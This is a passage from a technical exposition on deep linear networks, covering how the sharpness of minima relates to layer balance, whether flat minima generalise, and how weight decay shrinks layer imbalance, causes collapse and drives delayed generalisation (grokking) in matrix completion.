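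The criterion constrains only the top singular value of each layer. Suppose the target and both layers are diagonal matrices, and the target has diagonal entries 4 and 1. If the first layer has diagonal entries a1 and a2 and the second has b1 and b2, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are the four sums b_i² + a_j².

| First layer | Second layer | Squared norm | Imbalance, direction 1 | Imbalance, direction 2 | Sharpness |
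|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| (2, 1.6) | (2, 0.625) | 10.95 | 0 | 2.17 | 8 |
| (2.5, 1) | (1.6, 1) | 10.81 | 3.69 | 0 | 8.81 |
| (2, 4) | (2, 0.25) | 24.06 | 0 | 15.94 | 20 |

The second network is as flat as the balanced one, although its second direction is unbalanced and its norm is larger. The third has a smaller norm than the second but is sharper, because its imbalance is in the top direction. When the top direction is balanced, a2 can take any value between ½ and 2 without affecting the sharpness. Outside that range, the largest singular value of one of the layers comes from the second direction, as in the last row.

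*Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) proves that this pattern holds at any depth d. The proof assumes that the target has full rank and a unique largest singular value σ1, and that neither the input nor any hidden layer is narrower than the output. The lowest sharpness is dσ1^(2−2/d). To reach it, the layers must pass the top singular direction from one to the next, each stretching it by σ1^(1/d). After a rotation of the hidden coordinates, each layer splits into the number σ1^(1/d) and a separate block for the remaining directions. These blocks must multiply to the rest of the target and produce no curvature greater than that of the top direction, but they need not be balanced.

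With a 2×2 target and two layers, the network has eight weights, and its minima form a four-dimensional manifold. The flattest minima form a two-dimensional surface inside that manifold, with one coordinate for the rotation of the hidden layer and one for the balance of the second direction. The balanced minima form only curves on that surface.

Mulayoff and Michaeli had already shown that the flattest networks are what they call nearly balanced. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the first k layers of such a network together amplify no input by more than √d·σ1^(k/d), which is √d times as much as they amplify the top singular direction.

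Other work describes flat minima as balanced without qualification because it measures flatness differently. *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) uses the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues rather than the largest one, and rescales it when the matrix is not square. For two square layers of size n, the trace equals n(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²), so the minima with the smallest trace are those with the smallest norm, which are the balanced ones. In the table, the trace rises from 20 in the first row to 21.9 in the second, while the sharpness stays at 8. A process that reduces only the top eigenvalue can therefore stop at the second network, but one that reduces the norm or the trace cannot.

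These formulas assume that the data measure every direction equally. Marion and Chizat drop this assumption for networks with one output. If w* is the smallest-norm regressor among those that fit best and a is the variance of the inputs along it, the lowest sharpness is at least

d·a·‖w*‖^(2−2/d),

and they give an upper bound that agrees with this one for large d. In their experiments, training failed once the step size passed the value that this formula predicts, at every depth they tried. They also prove that gradient flow from small initial weights ends at a minimum whose sharpness is at most 4Λ/λ times the lowest possible, where Λ and λ are the largest and smallest variances of the inputs in any direction. The factor does not depend on width or depth. As in the scalar case, a small start leaves little sharpness for a second phase to remove.

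### Whether flat minima generalise better

Much of the interest in flatness comes from the idea that networks at flat minima perform better on new data. One argument for this is that the weights at a flat minimum need not be specified precisely. The network then has a short description, which suggests that it has not memorised chance features of its training set.

Ginsburg cites the objection that weights computing the same function can differ in sharpness. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They prove it for networks with rectifier units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In these networks, rescaling adjacent layers can make almost any minimum as sharp as one likes. They note that deep linear networks have the same scaling property. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding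 low-loss region does not solve the problem. For rectifier networks with one hidden layer, they prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum with nonzero layers, so all such minima count as equally flat.

This refutes the claim that a network must be at a flat minimum to generalise. It does not settle whether the lowest sharpness at which a function can be represented is informative about generalisation. In a linear network with uncorrelated, equal-variance inputs, that lowest value is dσ1^(2−2/d), which for a given depth depends only on the end-to-end product.

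Another reply is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling does not change. One such measure, adaptive sharpness, lets each weight vary in proportion to its size. In a scalar network this turns every entry of the Hessian at a minimum into 1 or −1, so the largest eigenvalue is d at all minima, as it should be for weights that compute the same function. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested such measures, mostly on transformers. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which could be associated with better or worse generalisation depending on the experiment. In several cases the sharper networks made fewer errors on data unlike the training set.

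Two more recent measures have done better. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes experiments on grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it performs well on new data. Relative flatness, which weights the curvature by the size of the weights, consistently predicted when performance on new data would improve, and training that steered networks away from flat solutions considerably delayed that improvement. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a correlation. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) measure flatness by a soft version of the Hessian's rank, roughly the number of non-negligible eigenvalues, instead of by the size of the eigenvalues. They show that this measure captures the expected gap between training and test performance when the network's confidence matches its accuracy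 and its errors are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its output. In their experiments, it estimated the gap more reliably than the baselines.

### When flatness selects a function

If the training inputs of a linear network span the whole input space, the best end-to-end product is unique, so all minima generalise equally well, as in the scalar case. Flatness can affect generalisation only when the data do not determine the product.

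Mulayoff and Michaeli consider regression in which some input directions never occur in training. Adding to W1 any matrix that maps every training input to zero leaves the loss unchanged, whatever the other weights are. The loss therefore has the same shape around the new network as around the original, so both have the same sharpness, even though they may respond quite differently to unseen inputs.

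Marion and Chizat nevertheless found a correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap in this setting. In five-layer networks trained on 15 examples with 20 input dimensions, a tenfold increase in sharpness went with a generalisation gap about 2.6 times as large. A large initial scale probably increases both. Gradient descent never changes how W1 acts on directions absent from the data, so large initial weights leave a large arbitrary response there, and they also lead to sharper minima.

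The situation is different when each measurement combines many entries of the unknown matrix, as in recovering a low-rank matrix from random linear measurements. Ding and colleagues show that the two-layer minima with the smallest scaled trace are those whose product X minimises the sum of the singular values of D1XD2, where D1 and D2 are matrices computed from the measurements. For suitable random measurements, D1 and D2 are close to the identity, and a small sum of singular values favours low rank. With high probability, all of these minima recover the true matrix exactly if the number of measurements is on the order of the matrix's rank times its larger dimension. In ordinary regression, by contrast, D2 gives zero weight to unseen input directions, so every X that fits the data gives the same sum, in agreement with Mulayoff and Michaeli.

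With partial measurements, the flat, balanced and smallest-norm solutions are no longer the same, but Ding and colleagues prove that the flat ones are nearly balanced and have nearly the smallest norm. Minimising the norm recovers the matrix from about as many measurements as minimising flatness measures such as the Hessian trace, so the theorem does not show an advantage for flatness over weight decay. For matrix completion, Ding and colleagues prove only approximate recovery, though their experiments suggest that recovery is exact. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues, 2023) extends the link to every depth above one. If the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, minimising the trace of the Hessian approximately minimises the sum of the singular values of the end-to-end product.

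Outside these models, sharpness can be low for reasons unrelated to the quality of the solution. Under the logistic loss, a network that classifies every training example correctly can reach a flatter region of the loss by becoming more confident. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that such networks can fit their training data at arbitrarily flat solutions, so flatness alone does not guarantee generalisation. A guarantee is possible where the solution is flat and the predictions are also uncertain. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that dataset size also matters, and that flat minima may generalise poorly when data are scarce. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that existing generalisation bounds based on flatness still change when layers are rescaled, the problem Dinh and colleagues raised.

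MacDonald and Vidal suggest that some parts of the set of flattest minima may generalise better than others. This cannot happen in their matrix factorisation problem, because every point of the set has the same end-to-end product. Testing the idea would require a task with incomplete data, where different points of the set can give different predictions.

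## Weight decay in scalar networks: exponential loss of imbalance

Weight decay breaks the conservation law by making every difference between squared weights shrink exponentially, at a rate that depends only on λ.

### The decay law

With the penalty (λ/2)Σw_i² added to the loss, gradient flow becomes

dw_i/dt = −εp/w_i − λw_i.

Multiplying by 2w_i gives the rate of change of each square:

d(w_i²)/dt = −2εp − 2λw_i².

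The term −2εp is the same for every layer, so it cancels from the difference between any two:

d(w_i² − w_j²)/dt = −2λ(w_i² − w_j²).

Each difference therefore equals its starting value times e^(−2λt). Ginsburg derives this law for any number of layers. The law does not depend on the residual or the product, so the imbalance shrinks at the same rate far from the manifold as near it.

The decay strength λ may also vary during training. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that each conserved quantity of gradient flow has a counterpart under weight decay, obtained by evaluating the quantity at the weights multiplied by e^(∫λ dt). For scalar layers, the imbalance therefore shrinks by the factor e^(−2∫λ dt). This factor depends only on the total decay so far, and if training continues without decay, the remaining imbalance stays constant.

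The law requires the same λ in every layer. If two layers have strengths λ1 and λ2, the weights can stop changing only where λ1w1² = λ2w2². With λ1 = 0.01 and λ2 = 0.04, for example, the first weight ends up twice as large as the second. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proves the corresponding condition for two-layer matrix networks with one output.

The conserved quantity also depends on the optimiser. Marcotte and colleagues show that in a two-layer scalar network, a simplified version of Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, conserves |w1| − |w2| instead of w1² − w2². If each weight also decays at rate λ, this quantity shrinks as e^(−λt).

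Evidence supports the exponential law outside linear networks too. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives it for any two groups of weights that can be rescaled against each other, with a correction for finite steps. The prediction closely matched the differences between squared channel norms in adjacent layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, during 100 epochs of minibatch training.

Even with three or more layers, weight decay reduces both the norm and the sharpness as the weights drift along the manifold, because it shrinks all the differences between the squared weights by the same factor. The largest squares fall and the smallest rise, while the product of all the squares stays close to 1, so their relative changes cancel. The sum of the squares falls because the falling squares are larger than the rising ones. The sharpness, which is the sum of the reciprocals of the squares, also falls because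 the small squares that are rising have the largest reciprocals.

The benefit of halving the imbalance depends on the minimum. At (10, 0.316, 0.316), halving it lowers the squared norm from 100 to 50 and the sharpness from 20 to 14. At (3.162, 3.162, 0.1), it lowers the squared norm from 20 to 10 and the sharpness from 100 to 26.

### The weight-decay band

To find where the first phase ends, Ginsburg follows the unregularised loss L = ½ε² while the weights move under the penalised one. Its rate of change is then

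dL/dt = −ε²p²Σ1/w_i² − λdεp.

The first term is the usual descent. The second comes from the shrinking of the weights, and it is positive when p lies between 0 and 1, where smaller weights mean a larger error. Factoring the expression gives

dL/dt = −p²(Σ1/w_i²)(p − 1)(p − 1 + λd/(pΣ1/w_i²)).

For positive p, the loss falls when the last two factors have the same sign. They have opposite signs only inside the weight-decay band,

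1 − λd/(pΣ1/w_i²) ≤ p ≤ 1.

L rises inside this band, although the penalised loss still falls. At the lower edge the product does not change, because the gradient increases it exactly as fast as weight decay reduces it.

Near the manifold, the band's width is about λd divided by the sharpness. The sharpness is smallest at the balanced point, where it equals d, so the band is about λ wide there and narrower at sharper minima. For λ = 0.01, the band is 0.01 wide at the balanced point and 0.0045 wide at the landing point (2.056, 0.486).

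Ginsburg says that the loss "can oscillate" once the weights enter the band and the second phase begins. In a two-layer network under gradient flow, however, the loss rises steadily in this phase because the weights cannot leave the band. At the top edge, p = 1, the gradient is zero and the decay pulls the product down. At the lower edge, the product stands still while the edge itself sinks as the imbalance shrinks. If p starts between 0 and the lower edge, the unregularised loss is therefore lowest at the boundary between the phases.

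### From (2, 0.1) with λ = 0.01

With λ = 0.01, the product obeys

dp/dt = (1 − p)(w1² + w2²) − 2λp,

and the imbalance is 3.99e^(−0.02t). The table follows the flow, with time converted into steps of size 0.1.

| Time | Equivalent steps | w1 | w2 | Product p | Unregularised loss | Imbalance | w1² + w2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.000 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.32 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 2.010 | 0.495 | 0.995 | 0.000011 | 3.80 | 4.29 |
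| 50 | 500 | 1.403 | 0.707 | 0.992 | 0.000032 | 1.47 | 2.47 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.139 | 0.870 | 0.990 | 0.000047 | 0.54 | 2.05 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 1.014 | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.000050 | 0.07 | 1.98 |
| Limit | | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.000050 | 0 | 1.98 |

The weights enter the band at about time 2.5, having lost only 5% of their imbalance. Over the next hundred units of time, they lose most of the rest, while the unregularised loss more than quadruples. That loss remains tiny, so a plot of it over the whole training run would look like a steep drop followed by a flat line.

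Gradient descent with η = 0.1 closely follows these figures. Apart from a small correction for finite steps, each step multiplies the imbalance by (1 − ηλ)² = 0.998. After 1,000 steps the imbalance is about 0.53, compared with 0.54 under gradient flow.

The final residual is −0.01. At any depth, the balanced solution misses the target by about λ when λ is small, which leaves an unregularised loss of about λ²/2. Reducing λ to 0.001 would make this loss a hundred times smaller, but the same reduction in imbalance would take ten times as long.

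### When the phases separate

Near the manifold, the residual shrinks at a rate equal to the sharpness, and the imbalance shrinks at the rate 2λ. In the example, these rates start at about 4.3 and 0.02, a ratio of more than 200. The ratio falls to about 100 as the network becomes balanced, because the sharpness falls while 2λ stays the same. Boursier and colleagues' more general theorem also gives a drift time of order 1/λ.

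With strong decay, the two processes overlap. If λ = 0.5, the imbalance has already fallen to 1.47 by time 1, roughly when the flow without decay reaches p = 0.99. The weights then approach the balanced point without first settling near an unbalanced minimum. The product at that point is only 0.5, half its target value.

A slow start can also make the two phases harder to distinguish. The sharpness determines how fast the loss falls only near the manifold, and a network that starts near the saddle may take longer than 1/(2λ) to escape. In that case, it loses most of its imbalance before the loss has fallen much. A very unbalanced network reaches the manifold quickly, so the phases separate more clearly.

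Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one, changes both rates. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves this case exactly for models that are linear in their weights. Suppose decay is weak and the optimiser adds it to the gradient before applying momentum. Weight components that do not affect the training predictions then shrink over a number of steps proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), so the usual choice β = 0.9 makes them shrink ten times faster than without momentum. If the optimiser instead shrinks the weights directly, momentum does not speed up this decay.

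Near its balanced minimum, the scalar network is close enough to linear for Kim's formulas to apply. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the imbalance shrinks by nearly 3% per step, while the residual oscillates with an amplitude that shrinks by about 5% per step. The residual therefore decays only about twice as fast as the imbalance, compared with more than 100 times as fast without momentum. A small λ is thus not enough to separate the phases if momentum is strong, and Kim's condition for a clean separation requires weight decay to be slow relative to both the effect of momentum and the curvature of the loss.

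### Too much decay: collapse to zero

A network can come to rest only when its imbalance has stopped changing, so under weight decay every stationary point is balanced. For two layers with weights of equal size w, the nonzero solution satisfies

w² = 1 − λ.

As λ rises, this solution moves towards the origin and merges with it at λ = 1. The origin is a saddle for λ < 1 and the only minimum for λ ≥ 1. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) describes the same merger for two scalar layers trained to reproduce their input.

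When λ = 1, the weights of a balanced network obey dw/dt = −w³ and approach zero slowly, as 1/√(2t). A weight that starts at 1 is still about 0.07 after 100 units of time.

Deeper networks collapse differently. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, explain why by setting all the layers equal. In the notation used here, the penalised loss becomes

½ − w^d + ½w^(2d) + (λd/2)w².

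The term −w^d lowers the loss as w grows from zero, and the last term, the weight penalty, raises it. With two layers both are proportional to w² and their combined coefficient is λ − 1, so the origin changes from a saddle to a minimum as λ rises past 1. With three or more layers, w^d is much smaller than w² near zero, so the penalty outweighs it and the origin is a local minimum for every positive λ. Ziyin, Li and Meng prove this for matrix networks with one output and at least three layers.

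The nonzero solutions for positive w satisfy

w^(d−2)(1 − w^d) = λ.

The left-hand side is zero at w = 0 and at w = 1, with a single peak between them. When λ is below the peak, there are two solutions. The larger w is a minimum, and the smaller w is a barrier between that minimum and the origin. The two solutions merge when λ reaches the peak and disappear above it. For three layers, they merge at w³ = ¼, where λ ≈ 0.472, so the product w³ drops abruptly from 0.25 to zero as λ passes this value.

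As λ increases, the nonzero minimum stops being the best solution before it disappears. For three layers, its penalised loss equals that of the origin at λ ≈ 0.397, where the product of the weights is ½. Between 0.397 and 0.472, a trained network can remain at the nonzero minimum even though setting all its weights to zero would give a lower penalised loss.

| Layers | λ above which zero is the better solution | λ at which the nonzero solution disappears | Product just before it disappears |
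|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.472 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.290 | 0.44 |
| Very many | approaches 0 | approaches 0.25 | approaches 0.5 |

Small initial weights lead to nearly balanced solutions, but in networks with three or more layers, they also mean that even weak decay can prevent learning. In a balanced four-layer network with λ = 0.01, weights that start below about 0.1 shrink to zero. Without decay, weights that start at 0.05 would eventually reach the manifold.

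Noise can free a trapped network, but this may take a long time. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) found that a three-layer network started in the collapsed state took more than 7,000 epochs to begin learning, whereas a randomly initialised one converged in about 10.

Ziyin and Ueda propose a different penalty, proportional to ‖w‖^(d+1) for d layers. Near zero it is weaker than the learning term w^d, so the origin is no longer a local minimum. Its gradient points along the weight vector, as with ordinary weight decay, so it still shrinks every imbalance by a common factor, but at a rate that depends on the current norm.

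### One collapse for each singular value

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) shows that the same transition occurs separately for each singular value of a matrix network's target. The result assumes that the input covariance and the input-output covariance share their singular directions. Once the layers are balanced and aligned with those directions, the penalised loss splits into independent scalar problems. If the inputs are also uncorrelated with unit variance, each problem is the one above with the target 1 replaced by a singular value s.

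For two layers, the nonzero solution in each direction shrinks continuously to zero as λ increases to s. For d ≥ 3, it disappears abruptly when λ reaches the scalar threshold times s^(2−2/d). For three layers, this happens at λ = 0.472s^(4/3).

Ladewig and colleagues use a target with singular values 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. In a two-layer network, the thresholds for λ equal these singular values. In a three-layer network, they are about 0.44, 0.21 and 0.095. As λ passes each threshold, the network loses its weakest remaining direction, so the rank of its end-to-end product falls from three to zero one step at a time. A decay strength that still lets the network learn the strongest pattern in the data can thus prevent it from learning a weaker one at all.

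The exact thresholds require shared singular directions. Without them, the learned directions rotate as λ changes, and the problem no longer splits into scalar ones. Simulations still showed successive transitions, though averaging over different small training sets blurred them. Ladewig and colleagues also found jumps in the effective rank (a soft count of the significant singular values) of a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits. Below a decay strength of about 0.02, its singular values no longer appeared suddenly, and the effective ranks of its layers began to differ. The linear description therefore fits the collapse under strong decay better than it fits training with the weak decay needed for two distinct phases.

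## Weight decay in matrix networks: drift along the manifold

All the minima of a scalar network compute the same function, so weak weight decay rearranges the weights and barely affects the predictions. In a matrix network, the data may not fully determine the end-to-end product, in which case the drift that removes layer imbalance can also change the function, usually towards lower rank.

### Every matrix imbalance shrinks at the rate 2λ

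With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², gradient flow moves each layer at the velocity

dW_k/dt = −∂L/∂W_k − λW_k.

Without the penalty, W_k W_kᵀ and W_{k+1}ᵀ W_{k+1} change at the same rate, which is why their difference stays constant. Weight decay adds −2λW_k W_kᵀ to the first rate and −2λW_{k+1}ᵀ W_{k+1} to the second. The contribution of the loss still cancels, so the imbalance D_k = W_k W_kᵀ − W_{k+1}ᵀ W_{k+1} obeys

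dD_k/dt = −2λD_k.

Every entry of every imbalance matrix therefore shrinks as e^(−2λt), as in the scalar case, for any loss that is a differentiable function of the end-to-end product.

Lindsey and Menon find the same exponential decay in a different flow. They fix the product W and reduce ½‖w‖² by steepest descent among weights with that product. For square layers and a full-rank W, the imbalance decays along this balancing flow as D(t) = D(0)e^(−2t). Running the flow λ times as fast makes the decay rate 2λ.

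The rates agree because the pull of weight decay, −λw, has one component along the set of weights with the current product and one perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component changes the product but not the imbalance. The gradient of the loss also conserves the imbalance because it is perpendicular to the set. Only the component along the set reduces the imbalance, and it is exactly λ times the velocity of the balancing flow.

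As an example, take a two-layer network whose target is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Its layers start as diagonal matrices that are balanced in the first direction but far from balanced in the second. The balancing flow then gives:

| λt | First layer | Second layer | Squared norm | Imbalance, direction 2 | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 4) | (2, 0.25) | 24.06 | 15.94 | 20 |
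| 0.25 | (2, 3.13) | (2, 0.32) | 17.87 | 9.67 | 13.77 |
| 0.72 | (2, 2) | (2, 0.5) | 12.25 | 3.75 | 8 |
| 1 | (2, 1.60) | (2, 0.63) | 10.94 | 2.16 | 8 |
| Limit | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The sharpness reaches its lowest possible value at λt = 0.72, when almost a quarter of the imbalance remains. Weight decay keeps moving the weights after that because the norm can still fall.

### The two-phase theorem

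The balancing flow is defined to keep the product fixed. In ordinary training, only the loss keeps the weights near the manifold of minima. Boursier and colleagues prove that it does so when λ is small, for a class of losses that extends well beyond linear networks.

They make two sets of assumptions. The first concerns the loss and the path without weight decay. The loss must be three times differentiable, with a third derivative that does not change too abruptly, and must belong to a broad class that includes polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. The path must also stay bounded, which excludes classification of separable data, where the weights grow forever. Together these conditions ensure that the path converges to a single landing point.

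The second set requires that the stationary points connected to the landing point form a smooth manifold, and that the curvature of the loss across it stay above some positive constant. Every point on the manifold is then a local minimum, and the loss pushes nearby weights back towards the manifold. A two-layer scalar network with target 1 meets the curvature condition everywhere, because its sharpness is never below 2.

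The theorem then describes the path in stages.

1. Over any fixed stretch of time, the path with weight decay converges to the path without it as λ goes to zero. At time t the two are at most λRte^(ct) apart, where R bounds the size of the weights and c bounds how quickly the gradient changes from place to place.

2. After a time of order ln(1/λ), the weights are close to the landing point but have not yet drifted noticeably. Any earlier and they might not have arrived. Much later, weight decay would already have moved them.

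3. At times of order 1/λ, the weights follow a slower flow along the manifold. With time measured as s = λt, this flow starts at the landing point and obeys dw/ds = −P(w)w, where P(w) projects onto the directions tangent to the manifold. It is the steepest descent of ½‖w‖² that stays on the manifold.

4. If training continues indefinitely, the weights end close to stationary points of the norm on the manifold. If the slow flow converges to a strict local minimum of the norm, the final weights converge to the same point as λ goes to zero.

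The approximation is already good at λ = 0.01. For weights starting at (2, 0.1), the slow flow predicts (1.405, 0.712) at time 50, and the true values are (1.403, 0.707).

The same example shows why the order of the two limits matters. If λ goes to zero first, at any fixed time, weight decay disappears and the path becomes ordinary gradient flow, which converges to the landing point (2.056, 0.486) as time goes to infinity. If time goes to infinity first, the weights reach a balanced point for every positive λ, and this point approaches (1, 1) as λ goes to zero. There is a second phase whenever the two limits differ, as they do here because a smaller λ slows the drift without shortening it.

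The proof tracks the landing point A(w), where gradient flow without weight decay would end if it started from w. In slow time the velocity of the weights is −w − ∇L/λ, and the main difficulty is that the coefficient of ∇L grows without bound as λ goes to zero. Moving along the gradient flow does not change its endpoint, so the ∇L/λ term has no effect on A(w), and only the effect of −w remains. On the manifold, the derivative of A is the projection P, so A(w) approximately obeys the equation of the slow flow. The curvature across the manifold keeps w close to A(w), so the weights also approximately follow the slow flow.

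In the two-layer scalar network, A(w) is the minimum that has the same imbalance as w and lies on the branch the flow would reach. Tracking A(w) therefore means tracking the imbalance, and the general proof reduces to the scalar decay law.

The last stage of the theorem is weaker for matrix networks. Rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer changes neither the product of the weight matrices nor the norm, so a minimum of the norm usually belongs to a continuous family of points with the same norm and is not strict. The theorem still shows that the final weights approach stationary points of the norm, but not which ones.

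### When the drift changes the function

Suppose the loss is the squared error and the training inputs span the input space. Then every minimum has the same end-to-end product. If the layers are square and the product has full rank, the slow phase is exactly the balancing flow of Lindsey and Menon. The weights change, but the function stays the same apart from a small error caused by the penalty. This is the matrix version of the second phase that Ginsburg described for scalars.

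Matrix completion is different because many products fit the known entries. Steepest descent of the norm can therefore both reduce the imbalance and move from one of these products to another. Which products it favours depends on how small the norm can be for each.

For two layers, ½‖w‖² is at least the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values, and balanced layers attain this bound. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) gives a short proof of the bound without assumptions about the shape or rank of W. Once the layers are balanced, ‖w‖ can fall further only if W changes.

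A 2×2 example shows how this favours low rank. Suppose the top-left entry is 2, the two off-diagonal entries are 1, and the last entry x is missing. The nuclear norm is √((2 − x)² + 4) for x below ½ and 2 + x above it. Its minimum is 2.5 at x = ½, the only value that gives a matrix of rank one.

However, minimising the nuclear norm does not always minimise the rank. If the top-left entry is 1 and the off-diagonal entries are 2, the rank-one completion has x = 4 and a nuclear norm of 5. Setting x = 1 gives singular values 3 and 1, which sum to 4, so weak decay drives a two-layer network towards a rank-two matrix.

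More layers strengthen the preference for low rank. In a balanced network of depth d, each layer has singular values σ_i^(1/d), so the penalty on the weights becomes

(λd/2) Σσ_i^(2/d).

The sum is a power of the Schatten quasi-norm with exponent 2/d, which is not a true norm for d above 2 because it violates the triangle inequality. As d grows, σ^(2/d) approaches 1 for every nonzero σ, so the sum approaches the rank. In the second example, a three-layer network has Σσ_i^(2/3) ≈ 3.08 at x = 1 and 2.92 at x = 4, so weight decay favours the rank-one completion at x = 4, which it does not with two layers.

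Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Linear Networks Dynamics*, prove that minimising the penalised loss over the weights gives the same lowest value as minimising the loss plus this penalty over matrices W, provided the hidden layers are at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. For two layers and a convex loss, they also show that every stationary point is either a global minimum or a saddle with downward curvature, so gradient descent reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point.

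With three or more layers, other local minima appear, and each corresponds to a local minimum of the problem for W. In an experiment with a three-layer network, smaller initial weights led to local minima of lower rank. Some local minima generalised better than the global one, so finding the lowest penalised loss is not always desirable.

Depth also changes how the penalty acts on weak singular values. Its slope with respect to σ_i is λσ_i^(2/d−1), which equals λ for two layers but grows without limit near zero for three or more. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) concludes that weak singular values shrink hardest, but for a flow that acts on the end-to-end matrix. Gradient flow on balanced layers multiplies each slope by dσ_i^(2−2/d), so weight decay alone gives dσ_i/dt = −dλσ_i, and the absolute speed falls as the singular value shrinks.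 The same factor also weakens the effect of the data, so a weak direction survives only if the slope of the loss is large enough to offset λσ_i^(2/d−1).

### Matrix completion and delayed generalisation

Boursier and colleagues test the theorem on a random 20×20 matrix of rank 3, with half of its entries observed. Their two-layer network has 10 hidden units, so it can represent any matrix of rank up to 10. A rank-10 matrix has 300 degrees of freedom, too many for the 200 observed entries to determine. A rank-3 matrix has only 111, so a preference for low rank can compensate for the missing entries.

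All weights start from a standard normal distribution, which is a large initialisation for this task. Gradient descent runs for ten million steps with λ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01. The test error covers the whole matrix. The table below combines the reported course of training with the imbalance that the decay law predicts.

| Time | Steps | Imbalance remaining | Training loss | Test error | Singular values of W |
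|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.8% | Close to zero | High | Large |
| 100 | 10,000 | 82% | Close to zero | High, about to improve | All but three start to fall |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 14% | Close to zero | Improving | Smaller ones still falling |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0000002% | Close to zero | Close to zero | Three remain, near their true values |

The first phase takes about a hundred steps and the second about a million. During the second, the squared norm of the weights falls and the network recovers the missing entries, while the training loss barely changes.

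This delay is an example of grokking. Power and colleagues coined the term in 2022 after observing the effect in a small transformer trained with weight decay to add numbers modulo a fixed number. According to Boursier and colleagues, the network first reaches a poor solution because its initial weights are large, and weight decay then takes a time of order 1/λ to move it to a better one.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an even simpler example with a single layer of three weights. The network must learn to add three numbers, but its only training example has inputs (1, 1, 1) and output 3. Every setting with w1 + w2 + w3 = 3 fits this example. From (4, 1, −5), gradient flow first adds the same amount to each weight and reaches (5, 2, −4). Weight decay then moves the weights in a straight line towards (1, 1, 1), where the network adds any three numbers correctly.

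The residual shrinks at the rate 3 + λ, and the distance to the correct rule along the plane shrinks at the rate λ. For test inputs with independent entries of mean zero and variance one, the expected squared error after landing is 42e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.01, the residual has fallen by 95% at time 1, but the expected error is still about 41. The error falls to 5.7 by time 100 and 0.1 by time 300.

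Whether the drift improves predictions depends on the task. The single training example fits the rule y = 3x1, whose weights are (3, 0, 0), equally well. If this were the true rule, a network that landed close to it would predict less accurately as it drifted towards (1, 1, 1). Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only optimisation and does not guarantee better predictions. In matrix completion, the second phase helps because the true matrix has low rank.

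They also observed the pattern in a two-layer network of 100 rectifier units, which the theorem does not cover because its loss is not smooth. The network fitted 10 training points by time 1 but came close to the true function only around time 100,000. In a diagonal linear network, which multiplies two weights for each input feature, the drift minimised the sum of the absolute values of the products. This favours functions that use few features, and the network recovered a target built from three Fourier terms. A much smaller initialisation could reach the same solution without weight decay, but training would take longer.

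Grokking can also happen without weight decay. In classification, the loss does not reach zero at finite weights, so gradient descent can keep improving the solution after the network labels every training example correctly. Without weight decay, this improvement tends to come later and less abruptly. In regression, gradient flow stops when it reaches the manifold, so any later improvement needs another source of movement, such as weight decay or noise.

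Momentum can speed up this drift. In *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2026), training first fits the data without regularisation and then adds weight decay with momentum β = 1 − 2√(λη). This is the highest momentum at which the weights decay along the flat directions without oscillating. It reduces the number of steps from order 1/(ηλ) to order 1/√(ηλ).

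With the step size and decay strength of the matrix-completion experiment, these estimates are 100,000 and about 300 steps, and β is about 0.994. The analysis replaces the loss near the landing point with a quadratic, so it assumes that the manifold is nearly straight. As in the scalar case, using such strong momentum from the start of training would make the two phases overlap, but fitting the data first keeps them separate.

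### A proof for finite steps

Boursier and colleagues' theorem is about gradient flow. Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* that gradient descent with weight decay also has two phases in a problem where the data leave part of the function undetermined.

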